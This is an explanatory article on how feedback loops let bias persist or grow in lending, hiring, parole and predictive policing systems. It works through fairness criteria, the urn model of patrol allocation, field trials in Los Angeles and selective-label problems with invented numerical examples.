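# How feedback loops amplify algorithmic bias in parole, lending and hiring

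## How a decision system shapes its own data

Banks, employers, courts and parole boards use statistical models to estimate whether a borrower will repay, a recruit will do the job well, or a prisoner will offend again after release. Analysts fit these models to records of past cases. A model's estimate informs a decision, and some of the decision's effects appear in the records that analysts use for the next model. A feedback loop here means that a system's decision changes something that the system, or its successor, later takes as input.

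Feedback loops matter to the debate about algorithmic bias because they could make a single early error last or grow. People who write about them often conflate the claims that a system is biased, that its bias lasts, and that its bias grows, but evidence for the first is not evidence for the other two.

### One loan application

A bank wants to know whether a loan applicant is able and willing to repay, but it cannot observe this. It can observe her income, her past borrowing and perhaps a credit score, which modellers call features. Training the model also requires a label, the recorded outcome that it learns to predict, and somebody has to define what counts as repayment. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2023), uses American credit records from 2003 in which a borrower counted as a bad risk after falling 90 days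 behind on a single account. Someone who paid everything back four months late would have the same label as someone who never paid. Features and labels are both proxies, measurable stand-ins for what the bank wants to know.

A bank fits a model to the features and labels of earlier borrowers, and the model gives an applicant an 80 per cent chance of repayment. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes the simplest decision rule, in which the bank approves everyone whose estimate exceeds a threshold and refuses everyone else. The threshold depends on the profit from a good loan and the loss from a bad one. Barocas and colleagues imagine a lender that loses six times as much on a bad loan as it earns on a good one. If p is the chance of repayment, that lender breaks even when p = 6(1 − p), so p = 6/7, or about 86 per cent. It therefore refuses the applicant at 80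 per cent, even though she would probably have repaid, and never learns whether she would have.

Standard classification theory assumes, as Barocas and colleagues point out, that nothing the decision-maker does with the features can influence the outcome. In lending, that assumption fails in several ways.

### Five ways back in

In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) started from 75 papers that mentioned feedback and machine learning and kept the 24 that studied loops in decision systems. They sorted the loops by the part of the pipeline that the decision alters, which gave them five loops. They then matched each loop to the kind of bias it can affect, using a vocabulary from Suresh and Guttag's *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic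 AI* (2026) still builds on that vocabulary in a list of nine sources of bias that includes "feedback bias".

The sampling loop changes which people the system makes decisions about. If a bank refuses most applicants from one community, others there may stop applying, and the bank's later data will include few people from that community. This leads to representation bias, where the data contain too few cases from one part of the population and the model predicts poorly for that group.

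In the individual loop, a decision changes the person it is about. When a parole board refuses release because of a high risk score, the prisoner stays out of work for longer and may actually be a higher risk when eventually released. Pagan and colleagues connect this loop with historical bias, in which the data accurately describe a world shaped by past unfairness.

In the feature loop, a decision changes a person's measurements without changing the person. A borrower's credit score rises if she repays a loan and falls if she defaults, while an applicant who is refused the loan has no chance to improve her score by repaying it. This loop affects measurement bias, in which a proxy tracks the real quantity less closely for some groups than for others.

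The model loop works through retraining, which means fitting a model again on data gathered since it was put to use. An employer sees the job performance only of the people it hired. Statisticians use the term selective labels for data like this, where outcomes exist only for people who received a favourable decision. The loop affects both representation bias and evaluation bias, because the test cases come from the same accepted people. A hiring model can therefore score well in testing while being inaccurate for many of the candidates the employer turned away. If the employer could learn the outcome for everybody, hired or not, retraining would not create the loop, however often it was done.

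Last, the outcome loop changes the outcome before anyone records it. A bank that judges a borrower risky may charge more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely. This creates measurement bias in the label, because a default that partly reflects the interest rate is recorded as a fact about the borrower alone.

Lending can contain all five loops at once. People also respond strategically, for instance by opening several credit lines to raise a score without becoming better able to repay. Pagan and colleagues class this as an "adversarial" feature loop. They concede that many papers claim to model changes in people's actual qualifications but often model only changes in what a decision-maker can observe. The difference affects the remedy, because better measurement can correct a credit score that understates someone's ability to repay but cannot undo two years spent in prison.

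Of the 24 papers, 14 deal with feature loops and only one with an outcome loop. These counts reflect what researchers have chosen to model and don't measure how common each loop is in banks or parole boards.

### What "bias" and "fair" mean

The word "bias" has a statistical sense and a moral sense. In statistics, an estimate is biased if it misses the true value in a consistent direction. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a textbook by Barocas and colleagues, gives the example of delivery estimates that are always a few hours too early. In the moral sense, bias is a disparity between groups that is objectionable for social reasons. A model can have either without the other. For example, a model that correctly predicts a group's lower repayment rate may be statistically unbiased even if the low rate results from decades of discrimination. Historical bias is bias in the moral sense. Measurement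 and representation bias usually begin as statistical errors and become a moral problem when the harm falls on one group.

Mistaking one source of bias for another leads to fixes that don't work. Suresh and Guttag tell a story of two engineers. One finds that a smile detector misses women's smiles too often, and she solves the problem by collecting more pictures of women. Her colleague, whose model rates female job candidates as unsuitable, also collects more data on women but sees no change. His labels are ratings given by people, and the new ratings repeat the same prejudice.

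Measuring a disparity also requires choosing what to compare. The table below uses invented numbers for a lender that scores each applicant high or low and approves all those with a high score and no one else.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay if approved | 50 | 32 |
| High score, approved | 50 (40 would repay) | 20 (16 would repay) |
| Low score, refused | 50 (10 would repay) | 80 (16 would repay) |
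| Share approved | 50% | 20% |
| Share approved among those who would repay | 80% | 50% |
| Repayment rate at high score / low score | 80% / 20% | 80% / 20% |

The base rate, the share of a group that has the outcome being predicted, is 50 per cent in group A and 32 per cent in group B. The lender selects 50 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B, so it does not meet demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates. Group B's selection rate is two fifths of group A's. In the United States, a ratio below four fifths usually counts as adverse impact.

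Equal opportunity compares only the people who would succeed. In lending, it requires that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced the criterion with a loan example much like this one. The lender here fails this test too, because it approves 80 per cent of creditworthy people in group A and only 50 per cent in group B. Its score is still calibrated, since people with the same score repay at the same rate in both groups. The lender can therefore truthfully claim that the score means the same thing for everyone, even though creditworthy members of group B have much worse odds of getting a loan. Criteria like these generally conflict when base rates differ, a problem that became famous through court risk scores.

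Feedback complicates demographic parity, equal opportunity and calibration. The lender could reach demographic parity by approving 30 of group B's low scorers at random, but about 24 of them would default, and the defaults would enter the next training set. Barocas and colleagues describe the same problem in hiring, where a company that picks carelessly from one group to match a quota gives that group a bad track record. To check equal opportunity, the lender must know how many refused applicants would have repaid. The table shows 10 in group A and 16 in group B, but the lender cannot observe either number because of selective labels. Calibration at the low score is just as hard to verify, for the same reason. Only demographic parity can be checked without knowing outcomes, which may be part of its appeal.

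### Bias that lasts and bias that grows

The table covers a single point in time, so it can show only static bias. Suppose the gap in approval rates starts at 30 percentage points. If it is still about 30 after several rounds of lending and retraining, the bias persists. If the lender's own decisions raise it to 36 and then 43, they amplify the bias. In the simplest model, each round multiplies the gap by a constant k. The gap persists when k is 1, grows when k is above 1 and shrinks when k is between 0 and 1.

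A widening gap between groups is evidence of a feedback loop only if the lender's own decisions caused it. A recession that closed the factories where most of group B worked would also widen the gap, with no loop involved. The timing of measurement also matters. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which simulates police patrols in Baltimore, defines amplification as a falling trend in equal treatment and finds that it can subside for a while and then intensify again. Anyone who measured only during the lull would have wrongly reported that the problem was over.

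Engineers' terms for these patterns mislead outsiders. In control theory, "positive feedback" means self-reinforcing and "negative feedback" means self-correcting, and neither term implies good or bad. Some writers on algorithms call a harmful loop a "negative feedback loop", though it is often positive in the engineer's sense. Pagan and colleagues prefer to ask where a system settles. Even a self-reinforcing loop often stops somewhere, since an approval rate, for example, cannot fall below zero, and the point where it stops may be fair or unfair.

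Researchers simulated an online platform with 1,000 users in two groups and a program that decided which users to show a certain item, then switched on one feedback loop at a time. With the sampling loop, users who received no recommendation left, newcomers tended to resemble those who stayed, and the second group shrank from 504 members to 89. With the individual loop, recommendations changed what people liked and drove the groups' interests further apart. The outcome loop created an error in a model that had started without one. With the feature loop, the program began by underestimating the second group's interest, but new observations of what those users did removed the error completely.

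In the model loop, predictions soon became accurate for the first group but stayed poor for the second for a long time. They eventually improved only because random noise occasionally pushed a member of the second group over the threshold, which gave the platform some data about that group. Statisticians call it exploration when a lender deliberately accepts a few such people to learn their outcomes.

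These are toy cases with starting conditions chosen to illustrate each loop, so they are not evidence of how often real loops do harm. They do show that a feedback loop does not necessarily make bias worse.

### Where the concern came from

Two works from 2016 did much to bring the idea to public attention. Kristian Lum and William Isaac published a simulation of drug policing in Oakland, and Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who had worked in finance, published the popular book *Weapons of Math Destruction*. O'Neil argued that certain models do damage at scale while staying hidden from the people they are used to judge. Scientific American's review of the book adds that those people often have no recourse when the model makes a mistake.

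O'Neil's main example from criminal justice is the LSI–R, a questionnaire that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending and includes a question about their first involvement with the police. In New York, she notes, Black and Latino males aged 14 to 24 were 4.7 per cent of the population but 40.6 per cent of the people police stopped and frisked, and more than nine in ten of all those stopped were innocent. An honest answer therefore partly reflects where the police were looking. In the loop she describes, a high score helps bring a longer sentence, so the prisoner spends more years among other offenders and comes home with a record that makes work harder to find. If he offends again, the model's prediction is counted as correct.

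Pagan and colleagues would call this an individual loop that starts from a measurement bias. Each step is plausible, but O'Neil argues for the steps without measuring them. One is open to doubt, because The American Scholar, which published the excerpt, introduced it by saying that such models had often made sentences shorter. Her examples also show that the effect depends on how the scores are used. Judges in Idaho and Colorado consulted them when sentencing, while Rhode Island used them only to choose prisoners for programmes to reduce reoffending. If those programmes work, a high score starts a loop that lowers the prisoner's risk.

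O'Neil's example of good feedback is baseball, where she describes statisticians comparing their predictions with new results every day of the season and correcting their errors. A lender can't do this for the people it refuses, because it doesn't learn whether they would have repaid. The contrast helps clarify the word "unchecked", which warnings about these systems often use but seldom define. An unchecked system is one in use without independent outcome data, regular audits by group, or a working way to contest and override decisions.

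### What the evidence can show

Mathematical models and simulations suit the study of feedback loops because a computer can run fifty rounds of lending in an afternoon. Researchers can use them to learn what follows from a set of assumptions and which assumption affects the outcome most, but not whether the assumptions hold at any actual bank. Pagan and colleagues complain that many earlier results rest on ad hoc assumptions, which make papers hard to compare.

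Most simulations leave out how people respond to a model's advice. Experiments with people can measure this, and random assignment lets researchers attribute changes in their decisions to the advice. But the setting is usually artificial, and volunteers making practice decisions for an hour may not behave like a parole board with a caseload.

Records of deployed systems capture real decisions and can establish that a disparity exists and how large it is, but they rarely show why. A prejudiced loan officer and an inherited difference in wealth can produce the same gap in approval rates. Random assignment sometimes helps researchers identify the cause. American courts assign bail judges almost at random, and some judges are stricter than others, which allowed economists to establish that detention before trial itself raises the likelihood of conviction. That is good evidence for one link in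 a feedback loop. Evidence for a whole loop in a working system is harder to get, because it requires data from several rounds of decisions and some way of knowing what would have happened without the system. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) explains that a single test on stored data can detect static bias, but amplification becomes visible only when researchers watch a system run or simulate it running.

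Tests of corrective measures measure only whether a particular change reduced a particular gap over a particular period. The length of that period matters. Pagan and colleagues observe that fairness corrections that work at first often do less well after several rounds of decisions, because their designers assumed that the population would not change.

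## Predictive policing: proofs, simulations and a field trial

Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will happen from records of past crime, and police departments use the forecasts to decide where to send patrols. The resulting arrests enter the criminal records used to calculate parole scores, though the forecasts don't decide who gets a loan or a job. The feedback loop in policing has the same structure as the one in lending, because patrols discover crime only where they are sent. Researchers have worked out the mathematics of the policing loop in unusual detail.

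### Drug crime in Oakland

The places where police record the most crime may not be where most crime occurs. Measuring the difference requires a second source of data on the same crime. Lum and Isaac (2016) chose drug offences for their study of biased training data, *To Predict and Serve?*, because public health surveys also collect data on drug use.

Lum describes the data in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), where she worked. The police data covered drug incidents recorded in Oakland in 2010 and 2011, whether or not police arrested anyone. For comparison, the researchers estimated how many drug users lived in each part of the city by combining a national drug survey with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents that matches census figures.

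Recorded drug arrests were 200 times higher in West Oakland and near International Boulevard than elsewhere, according to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland*. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) later took figures for individual areas from the same data in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. The area with the most recorded drug incidents had 609 and a randomly chosen area had 7, a ratio of 87 to 1. Estimated drug use in those areas differed much less, at 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day, a ratio of about 1.6 to 1.

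Isaac and Lum fed the police records into an algorithm published by researchers at PredPol, one of the largest American vendors at the time. It adapts a model of earthquake aftershocks and predicts the crime rate λ in one square of the map at time t:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

The square has a constant background rate μ, and each tᵢ is the time of an earlier recorded crime there. Each recorded crime raises the prediction by an amount that depends on θ, and ω determines how quickly the increase fades. The formula does not use race, but it counts only crimes that the police recorded.

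The algorithm would have disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods, according to The Markup (2021). This result shows only static bias. When the researchers then assumed that officers would find additional crime wherever the algorithm sent them, it began to choose those places even more often. That increase depends on the assumption.

Critics objected that people don't always take drugs at home, so a map of where users live is a poor guide to drug crime. Lum replied that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65 per cent of the recorded incidents were for possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. She also argued that the loop doesn't depend on the map, because even if the police started with representative data, the algorithm would make it unrepresentative.

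### The urn model

To prove why this happens, Ensign and colleagues modelled a city with two areas, A and B, and one police officer. An urn holds one ball for every crime on record, red for area A and black for area B. Each morning the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the area of that colour. If she discovers a crime, she adds another ball of the same colour. The goal is for each area's share of patrols to match its share of crime. The researchers made two assumptions that are generous to the police, that the officer discovers crime at the true local rate and that she has no prejudice.

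When crime rates are equal, the share of patrols stays, on average, where it started, even if that starting share was wrong. Only days when the officer adds a ball matter, because days without a discovery leave the urn unchanged. If the urn holds n balls and a fraction x of them are red, the next ball added is red with probability x, in which case the red share becomes (nx + 1)/(n + 1). Otherwise it becomes nx/(n + 1). Weighting each result by its probability gives an average of (nx + x)/(n + 1), which equals x.

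In a single run, the share of red balls fluctuates less and less as the urn fills, and it settles at a random value drawn from the beta distribution Beta(n_r, n_b), where n_r and n_b are the numbers of red and black balls at the start. The average of this distribution is the starting share, n_r/(n_r + n_b), so on average an initial disparity persists but is not amplified. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely. If it starts with 609 red and 379 black, the counts for the two Oakland areas with the most recorded drug incidents, area A would keep about 62 per cent of patrols, give or take a point or two, even if crime in the two areas were identical.

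Now let a visit to A turn up a crime 10 per cent of the time and a visit to B 11 per cent. If B has a share y of the balls, the probability that the next new ball is also B's is

0.11y / (0.11y + 0.10(1 − y))

At y = 50 per cent the formula gives 52.4 per cent, which happens to be B's correct share of patrols. At 90 per cent it gives 90.8, and for every share between 0 and 100 per cent it gives a number larger than y. B's share therefore keeps drifting upwards, even after it passes the correct share. Ensign and colleagues prove that it ends at 100 per cent with probability 1, so a difference of one percentage point in crime eventually leaves area A with no patrols.

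Convergence can take a very long time. In this example, the number of B's balls must grow about 2,000-fold before its ratio to A's doubles. Software that drops old records, as PredPol did, shifts patrols much faster because recent discoveries make up more of its data. Ensign and colleagues imitated this by giving each ball a 1 per cent chance of being removed each day. They ran 1,000 simulations of 1,000 days each with the Oakland figures, and the urn converged on sending every patrol to the area with more crime.

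### Adding reports from residents

Real police records also include crimes reported by residents, who can phone the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. In an example using the two busiest Oakland areas, with estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, discovered and reported crime have equal weight, and residents are assumed to report crime in proportion to its true rate.

A day on which the officer patrols A adds 3.69 balls for A, half of them from discoveries and half from reports, and 1.41 balls for B from reports alone. A day in B adds 1.845 balls for A and 2.82 for B. If A receives a share x of the patrols, the average number of new balls per day is 1.845 + 1.845x for A and 4.665 + 0.435x in total. The urn settles when A's share of the new balls equals x:

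1.845 + 1.845x = x(4.665 + 0.435x)

0.435x² + 2.82x − 1.845 = 0

The only root between 0 and 1 is x ≈ 0.599, so A ends with 59.9 per cent of patrols. Its correct share is 3.69/(3.69 + 2.82), or 56.7 per cent. The same calculation for the busiest area and the randomly chosen one gives the busiest area 65.9 per cent of patrols, compared with a correct share of 61.0 per cent.

| Long-run share of patrols for the busiest area | Against the second busiest | Against a random area |
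|---|---|---|
| Correct share | 56.7% | 61.0% |
| Discovered crime only | 100% | 100% |
| Discovered and reported crime, equal weights | 59.9% | 65.9% |

Reports greatly reduce the runaway effect, cutting the error from 43 percentage points to about 3, but as Ensign and colleagues stress, they do not remove it. Their paper also offers a simplified formula for cases where reports greatly outweigh the difference in discovered crime. For the first pair of areas it gives about 65 per cent, which overstates the remaining error.

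Their fix filters the data fed to the software without changing the software itself. When the officer discovers a crime in A, she keeps the record with a probability equal to B's share of patrols, and for a crime in B she uses A's share. If x is A's share of patrols and the crime rates are λ_A and λ_B, the chance of adding a record on a given day is x × λ_A × (1 − x) for A and (1 − x) × λ_B × x for B. Both contain the factor x(1 − x), so new records arrive in the ratio λ_A to λ_B, however patrols are divided.

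Suppose 90 of 100 patrols go to A and 10 to B, and every patrol discovers one crime. The filter keeps about 9 of A's 90 records and 9 of B's 10, which correctly shows that crime is equal, but it discards 82 of the 100 records. Survey statisticians avoid that waste by keeping every record and giving less weight to those from heavily sampled places. Lenders and employers can also use this method.

Ensign and colleagues tested the filter on the PredPol algorithm with simulated crime in Oakland. They ran the simulated year 300 times, training the program each day on the previous 180 days of records. Without the filter, the forecasts varied widely between runs and did not settle at the correct split, even when the data included many reports from residents. With the filter, the forecasts were still noisy but fluctuated around the correct split. The filter corrects only for where officers go, so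 the system will still learn the wrong rates if officers record a larger share of what they see in one neighbourhood, or if residents of another seldom call the police.

### A rule that preserves bias and a rule that amplifies it

*Bias in algorithms* (2022), a report by the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), describes a similar simulation with two invented districts. The districts had identical crime, residents reported none of it, and district 1 started with 20 per cent of patrols and district 2 with 80 per cent. The outcome depended on how FRA used crime records to allocate patrols. When it allocated them in proportion to recorded crime, the split stayed at 20 to 80 throughout. When it used naive Bayes, a simple machine-learning classifier, all patrols were going to district 2 after about 40 weeks.

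The proportional rule kept the bias because, when crime is equal in both districts, 80 per cent of patrols produce 80 per cent of discoveries, and the rule turns those into 80 per cent of the next patrols. The urn with equal rates behaves the same way. Amplification requires a rule that turns 80 per cent of the records into more than 80 per cent of the patrols. A rule that squares the odds between the districts, for example, would turn 4 to 1 into 16 to 1, or 94 per cent, and one round later into 256 to 1. FRA attributes the runaway to the tendency of machine-learning models to overreact to small differences, including chance ones. Even when the agency started with an equal split, naive Bayes sent every patrol to one district, choosing each district in five of the ten runs. The cut-off that lenders use is also an extreme rule, since applicants just above it and just below it receive opposite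 decisions.

FRA also found runaway loops under proportional allocation when true crime differed between the districts and residents reported little or none of it, as the urn proof predicts. Without reports from residents, patrols could all end up in the district with less crime if its crime was easier to see.

A second FRA simulation used an earthquake-style model with 25 areas and sent most patrols to the top five. Crime was the same everywhere, but five areas had historical rates 50 per cent higher than the rest. After a simulated year, the forecasts for those five had risen and the others had fallen. The model still exaggerated the top areas when it started with accurate records. FRA concluded that cleaning historical data does little by itself, while a mathematical limit on extreme predictions had some success. The agency assumed throughout that a police visit makes detection five times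 as likely and that nobody questions the computer's advice, so the simulation's timings are weak evidence about a real city.

A police department that stops using predictive software must still decide where to send patrols, so the Baltimore study, *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, compares PredPol's method with conventional hot-spot policing, in which analysts map recent crime and send officers to the densest areas. Over 300 simulated days, PredPol had the highest average detection rate in seven of eight scenarios and the smallest gap in police presence between Black and White neighbourhoods in five. When the data included all types of crime, the bias was sometimes towards over-policing White neighbourhoods, the opposite of the Oakland result. The researchers warn that PredPol amplified bias faster and might do worse in the long run, but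 their detailed results are more mixed. Hot-spot policing also had a feedback loop, and in five of the eight scenarios the racial gap in police presence changed fastest when patrols followed maps of the past month's crime.

### The Los Angeles trial

PredPol responded to the Oakland study by saying that it used neither drug offences nor arrests to make its predictions. The company also argued that leaving out race removed the possibility of civil rights violations, a weak argument given how closely neighbourhood and race are related in many American cities. Its point about data is stronger, because if the software learns only from burglaries and car thefts that victims report, officers can't inflate the figures just by being in an area.

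In a reply published by HRDAG, Lum said that she and Isaac had used drug crime because independent surveys exist for it, and that their data included incidents without an arrest. She argued that any police data will be uneven, whether because of police attention or residents' willingness to call. Her reply supports the claim that forecasts can inherit bias, but it gives less support to the claim that the bias grows, which requires patrols to add to the records.

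Two researchers behind PredPol's algorithm took part in a randomised trial with real patrols. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analyses arrests from the trial, which ran in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. The algorithm chose the boxes on randomly selected days and a police analyst chose them on the others, without the officers knowing which.

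The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between the algorithm's days and the other days, across whole divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40). Total arrests in each division were also about the same. Inside the boxes, however, arrests roughly doubled on the algorithm's days. Brantingham and colleagues attribute the increase to the larger number of crimes in the algorithm's boxes, since arrests per reported crime were no higher.

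| Division | Arrests / crimes in analysts' boxes | Arrests / crimes in algorithm's boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 / 221 (14.9%) | 61 / 714 (8.5%) |
| North Hollywood (algorithm's figures adjusted for fewer days) | 34 / 485 (7.0%) | 57 / 1,021 (5.6%) |
| Southwest | 102 / 993 (10.3%) | 208 / 1,937 (10.7%) |

This is evidence against the fear that a computer's map would immediately make officers arrest more Black and Latino people. But the trial compared the algorithm with analysts who were also choosing places to target, so, as Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot show whether arrests were biased on both the algorithm's days and the analysts' days. They also had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest, and there were few arrests inside the boxes. In Southwest, Black people accounted for 70 per cent of arrests in the analysts' boxes and 76 per cent in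 the algorithm's, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in a trial of this size.

The design was also badly suited to finding a feedback loop. The algorithm's maps and the analysts' maps alternated from day to day within the same division, so crimes that officers recorded on algorithm days entered the same police files that analysts could consult on their own days. Any distortion that built up in the files could affect both sides of the comparison. The Baltimore researchers similarly criticize the trial for not examining where police become concentrated after long use of the algorithm.

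*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) came closer to measuring the individual steps of a feedback loop. In November 2019, a police department serving more than a million people added two kinds of burglary to the crimes behind its PredPol maps, which changed the boxes shown to officers. The software kept computing the old boxes but didn't send them out, so Jabri could compare places with similar predicted risk, some on the officers' maps and some not.

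Including boxes on the map reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes, from an average of about 9, and did not seem to push crime into neighboring areas. Weaker evidence suggested that recorded traffic incidents rose. Arrests for serious violent crime fell among white people but did not clearly fall among Black people, so the racial disparity widened.

A patrol lowers the next forecast for an area if the software learns from burglaries, which patrols deter, so the loop corrects itself, but raises the forecast if the software learns from offences that officers find by looking for them. Jabri therefore concludes that the direction of the loop depends on which crimes a department feeds into the system. The study had no data on where officers actually drove. It measured the effects of patrols but did not track how the forecasts changed as the software was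 repeatedly retrained.

### When victims don't report

Relying on victims' reports weakens the patrol loop but introduces a different bias. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) used a survey that asked about 10,000 residents of Bogotá whether they had been victims of crime and had told the police. In the first half of 2014, the share of victims who reported ranged from 13 per cent in one district to 33 per cent in others.

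The researchers simulated six years of crime to match the survey and deleted the crimes that went unreported. They then trained a model like PredPol's on the remaining crimes and used it to pick the 50 one-kilometre squares with the most predicted crime. The district of Usaquén had the highest rate of victimisation in the city and the lowest rate of reporting, and the model gave it only about a fifth of the hot spots it should have had. Kennedy, where 28 per cent of victims reported the crime, received 26 per cent too many hot spots. On average, a square in Rafael Uribe Uribe had to have 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy before the model would select it. A much simpler model, based on a moving average of past crime, produced similar errors.

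Dividing each prediction by the district's reporting rate brought the number of hot spots per district closer to the truth. The model still often chose the wrong squares, because this correction raises the predictions for every square in a district by the same factor. Correcting individual squares would take a separate survey in each of hundreds of small areas.

The Bogotá simulation does not send out patrols, so the bias it shows arises without a feedback loop and would last as long as reporting habits did. The direction of that bias is hard to predict. Akpinar and colleagues cite American research in which assaults with a Black offender and a Black victim had the highest reporting rate, 44 per cent against 25 to 33 per cent for other pairings. Policing may also change reporting habits. FRA notes from its surveys that people who felt police had stopped them because of their ethnicity trusted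 the police less, and that distrust is one reason victims do not report crimes. Heavy patrols could therefore reduce recorded crime without changing the amount of actual crime, though none of these simulations includes that effect.

### Predictive policing in 2026

Police forces adopted these systems well before researchers had established how they behave. By 2022 the Dutch police were using one nationwide, according to FRA. Baltimore police had used predictive models since about 2018 without first studying their likely long-term effects in the city. The Baltimore researchers, writing in February 2026, still found few studies that compare predictive policing with the methods it replaces. They recommend that each city simulate a system on its own data before using it, because bias in Baltimore ran in a different direction than in Oakland. Outsiders have had trouble checking the software in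 use because, as The Markup reported in 2021, vendors had not made their raw data public.

Some researchers now audit crime records instead of forecasting crime. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (November 2026) describes a method that groups areas with similar crime records to find those whose reporting patterns differ from their peers'. A police department could use it to decide where a victim survey is most needed. The method cannot estimate how much crime is missing from the records, and an unusual pattern does not prove unfair treatment.

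## Models of systems that learn only from the people they accept

Reports from residents can partly correct a police forecast, but nobody can report whether an applicant would have repaid a loan that the bank refused. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, describe the same gap in bail records, which show missed court dates only for defendants whom a judge released. This gap, known as selective labels, also makes a new model hard to test because the test data come from the decision system that the model is supposed to improve, as D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*.

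### A lender that never finds out

Suppose a lender breaks even when 75 per cent of its borrowers repay, so that one default costs as much as three good loans earn. In both of the two groups it serves, 80 per cent of applicants would repay, but the lender doesn't know this. It has made 20 loans to each group, of which group A repaid 17 (85 per cent) and group B repaid 14 (70 per cent). Suppose also, for simplicity, that it treats everyone in a group alike and lends to a group only if its estimated repayment rate for that group is at least 75 per cent.

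Group A gets loans, so the lender can correct its estimate of the group's repayment rate. If 80 of the next 100 borrowers repay, A's record becomes 97 out of 120, or 81 per cent, and it approaches 80 per cent with more loans. Group B's record stays at 14 out of 20 indefinitely because the group gets no loans.

This can start by chance, without any prejudice. A group that truly repays at 80 per cent will produce 14 or fewer repayments in 20 loans about one time in five. The lender would also stop lending to group A if A's next three borrowers all defaulted, which would happen about one time in 125, because A's record would then fall to 17 out of 23, or 74 per cent.

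Overestimates don't last. If the lender overestimates a group that really repays at 70 per cent, it lends to the group and loses money, and the defaults pull its estimate below 75 per cent. Underestimating a group also costs money, but the missed profit never appears in the accounts. By the lender's own estimate, 20 more loans to group B would bring 14 repayments and 6 defaults, a loss equal to the profit on four good loans. The true expectation is 16 repayments and 4 defaults, a gain of the same size. Exploratory loans would reveal this, but a lender that trusts its records expects them to lose money.

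The bias here persists but doesn't grow. The lender approves everyone in group A and no one in group B at the start, and still does after a thousand loans. The gap between its estimates for the two groups even shrinks, from 15 percentage points to 10, because the estimate for A falls.

Real lenders differ from this one in ways that mostly weaken the trap. They score individuals, so some members of group B would get loans, and their repayments would give the lender evidence about similar people it had refused. A lender might also see on a later credit report that someone it turned down had repaid another bank. Employers rarely learn how a rejected candidate performed elsewhere. A parole board may eventually see how a prisoner behaves after serving a full sentence, but it had to predict how he would behave if released earlier.

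### Filling in the blanks

The lender's error lasts because its data leaves out the applicants it refused. If the lender includes them, whether the error grows depends on how it handles them. Suppose 20 more people from group B apply, and the lender refuses them all and adds them to its training data with a made-up outcome.

| How the lender records the 20 refused applicants | Group B's record | New estimate |
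|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 14 of 20 | 70% |
| Enters them all as defaults | 14 of 40 | 35% |
| Enters 70 per cent of them as repaid, to match its estimate | 28 of 40 | 70% |
| Enters the likelier outcome for each, which is repayment | 34 of 40 | 85% |

Recording refused applicants as defaults amplifies the bias. After 100 refusals, group B's record would be 14 out of 120, or 12 per cent, and the gap between the groups' estimates would grow from 15 points to nearly 70. An employer makes the same mistake if it trains a model on past hiring decisions and treats everyone it didn't hire as not good enough.

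Invented records that match the existing estimate leave it at 70 per cent but make the error harder to correct. Adding 100 of them brings group B's total to 84 repayments out of 120. If the lender then made 20 real loans and 16 borrowers repaid, the estimate would rise only to 71 per cent. Without the invented records, the same loans would have raised it to 75 per cent, enough for the lender to continue lending.

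Filling in each missing outcome with the more likely result helps group B only because its estimated repayment rate, 70 per cent, is above half, so every blank becomes a repayment. If the estimate had been 45 per cent, the same rule would have turned every blank into a default. A model's own predictions can therefore preserve a bias, remove it or make it much worse, depending on how the lender converts them into labels.

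### Fairness corrections on incomplete records

A lender worried about bias might adjust its cut-offs until its records showed equal opportunity, as Hardt and colleagues proposed. In *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) proved that a model can satisfy equal opportunity in the records and still violate it among applicants.

A lender's records can hide a difference in how a model treats two groups, as an invented example shows. Each group has 100 creditworthy applicants. In group A, 80 have high scores and 20 have low scores, and the lender used to approve them all. In group B, 60 have high scores and 40 have low scores, and the lender used to approve everyone with a high score but only 15 of those with low scores. It now adopts a model that approves only applicants with high scores. Among the creditworthy borrowers in the lender's records,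 the model approves 80 of 100 in group A and 60 of 75 in group B, or 80 per cent of each. Among all creditworthy applicants, it approves 80 per cent of group A and 60 per cent of group B. The rates differ because the records omit the 25 creditworthy people in group B whom the lender used to refuse, and the model would refuse them too.

Kallus and Zhou call the cause a "disparate benefit of the doubt". Past decision-makers took chances on unpromising applicants from one group but not the other, so the creditworthy people on record from the second group look better on paper than that group's creditworthy applicants overall. In a simulation of 100,000 loan applicants, the usual correction always held the disadvantaged group to a higher standard than a correction based on complete data would have.

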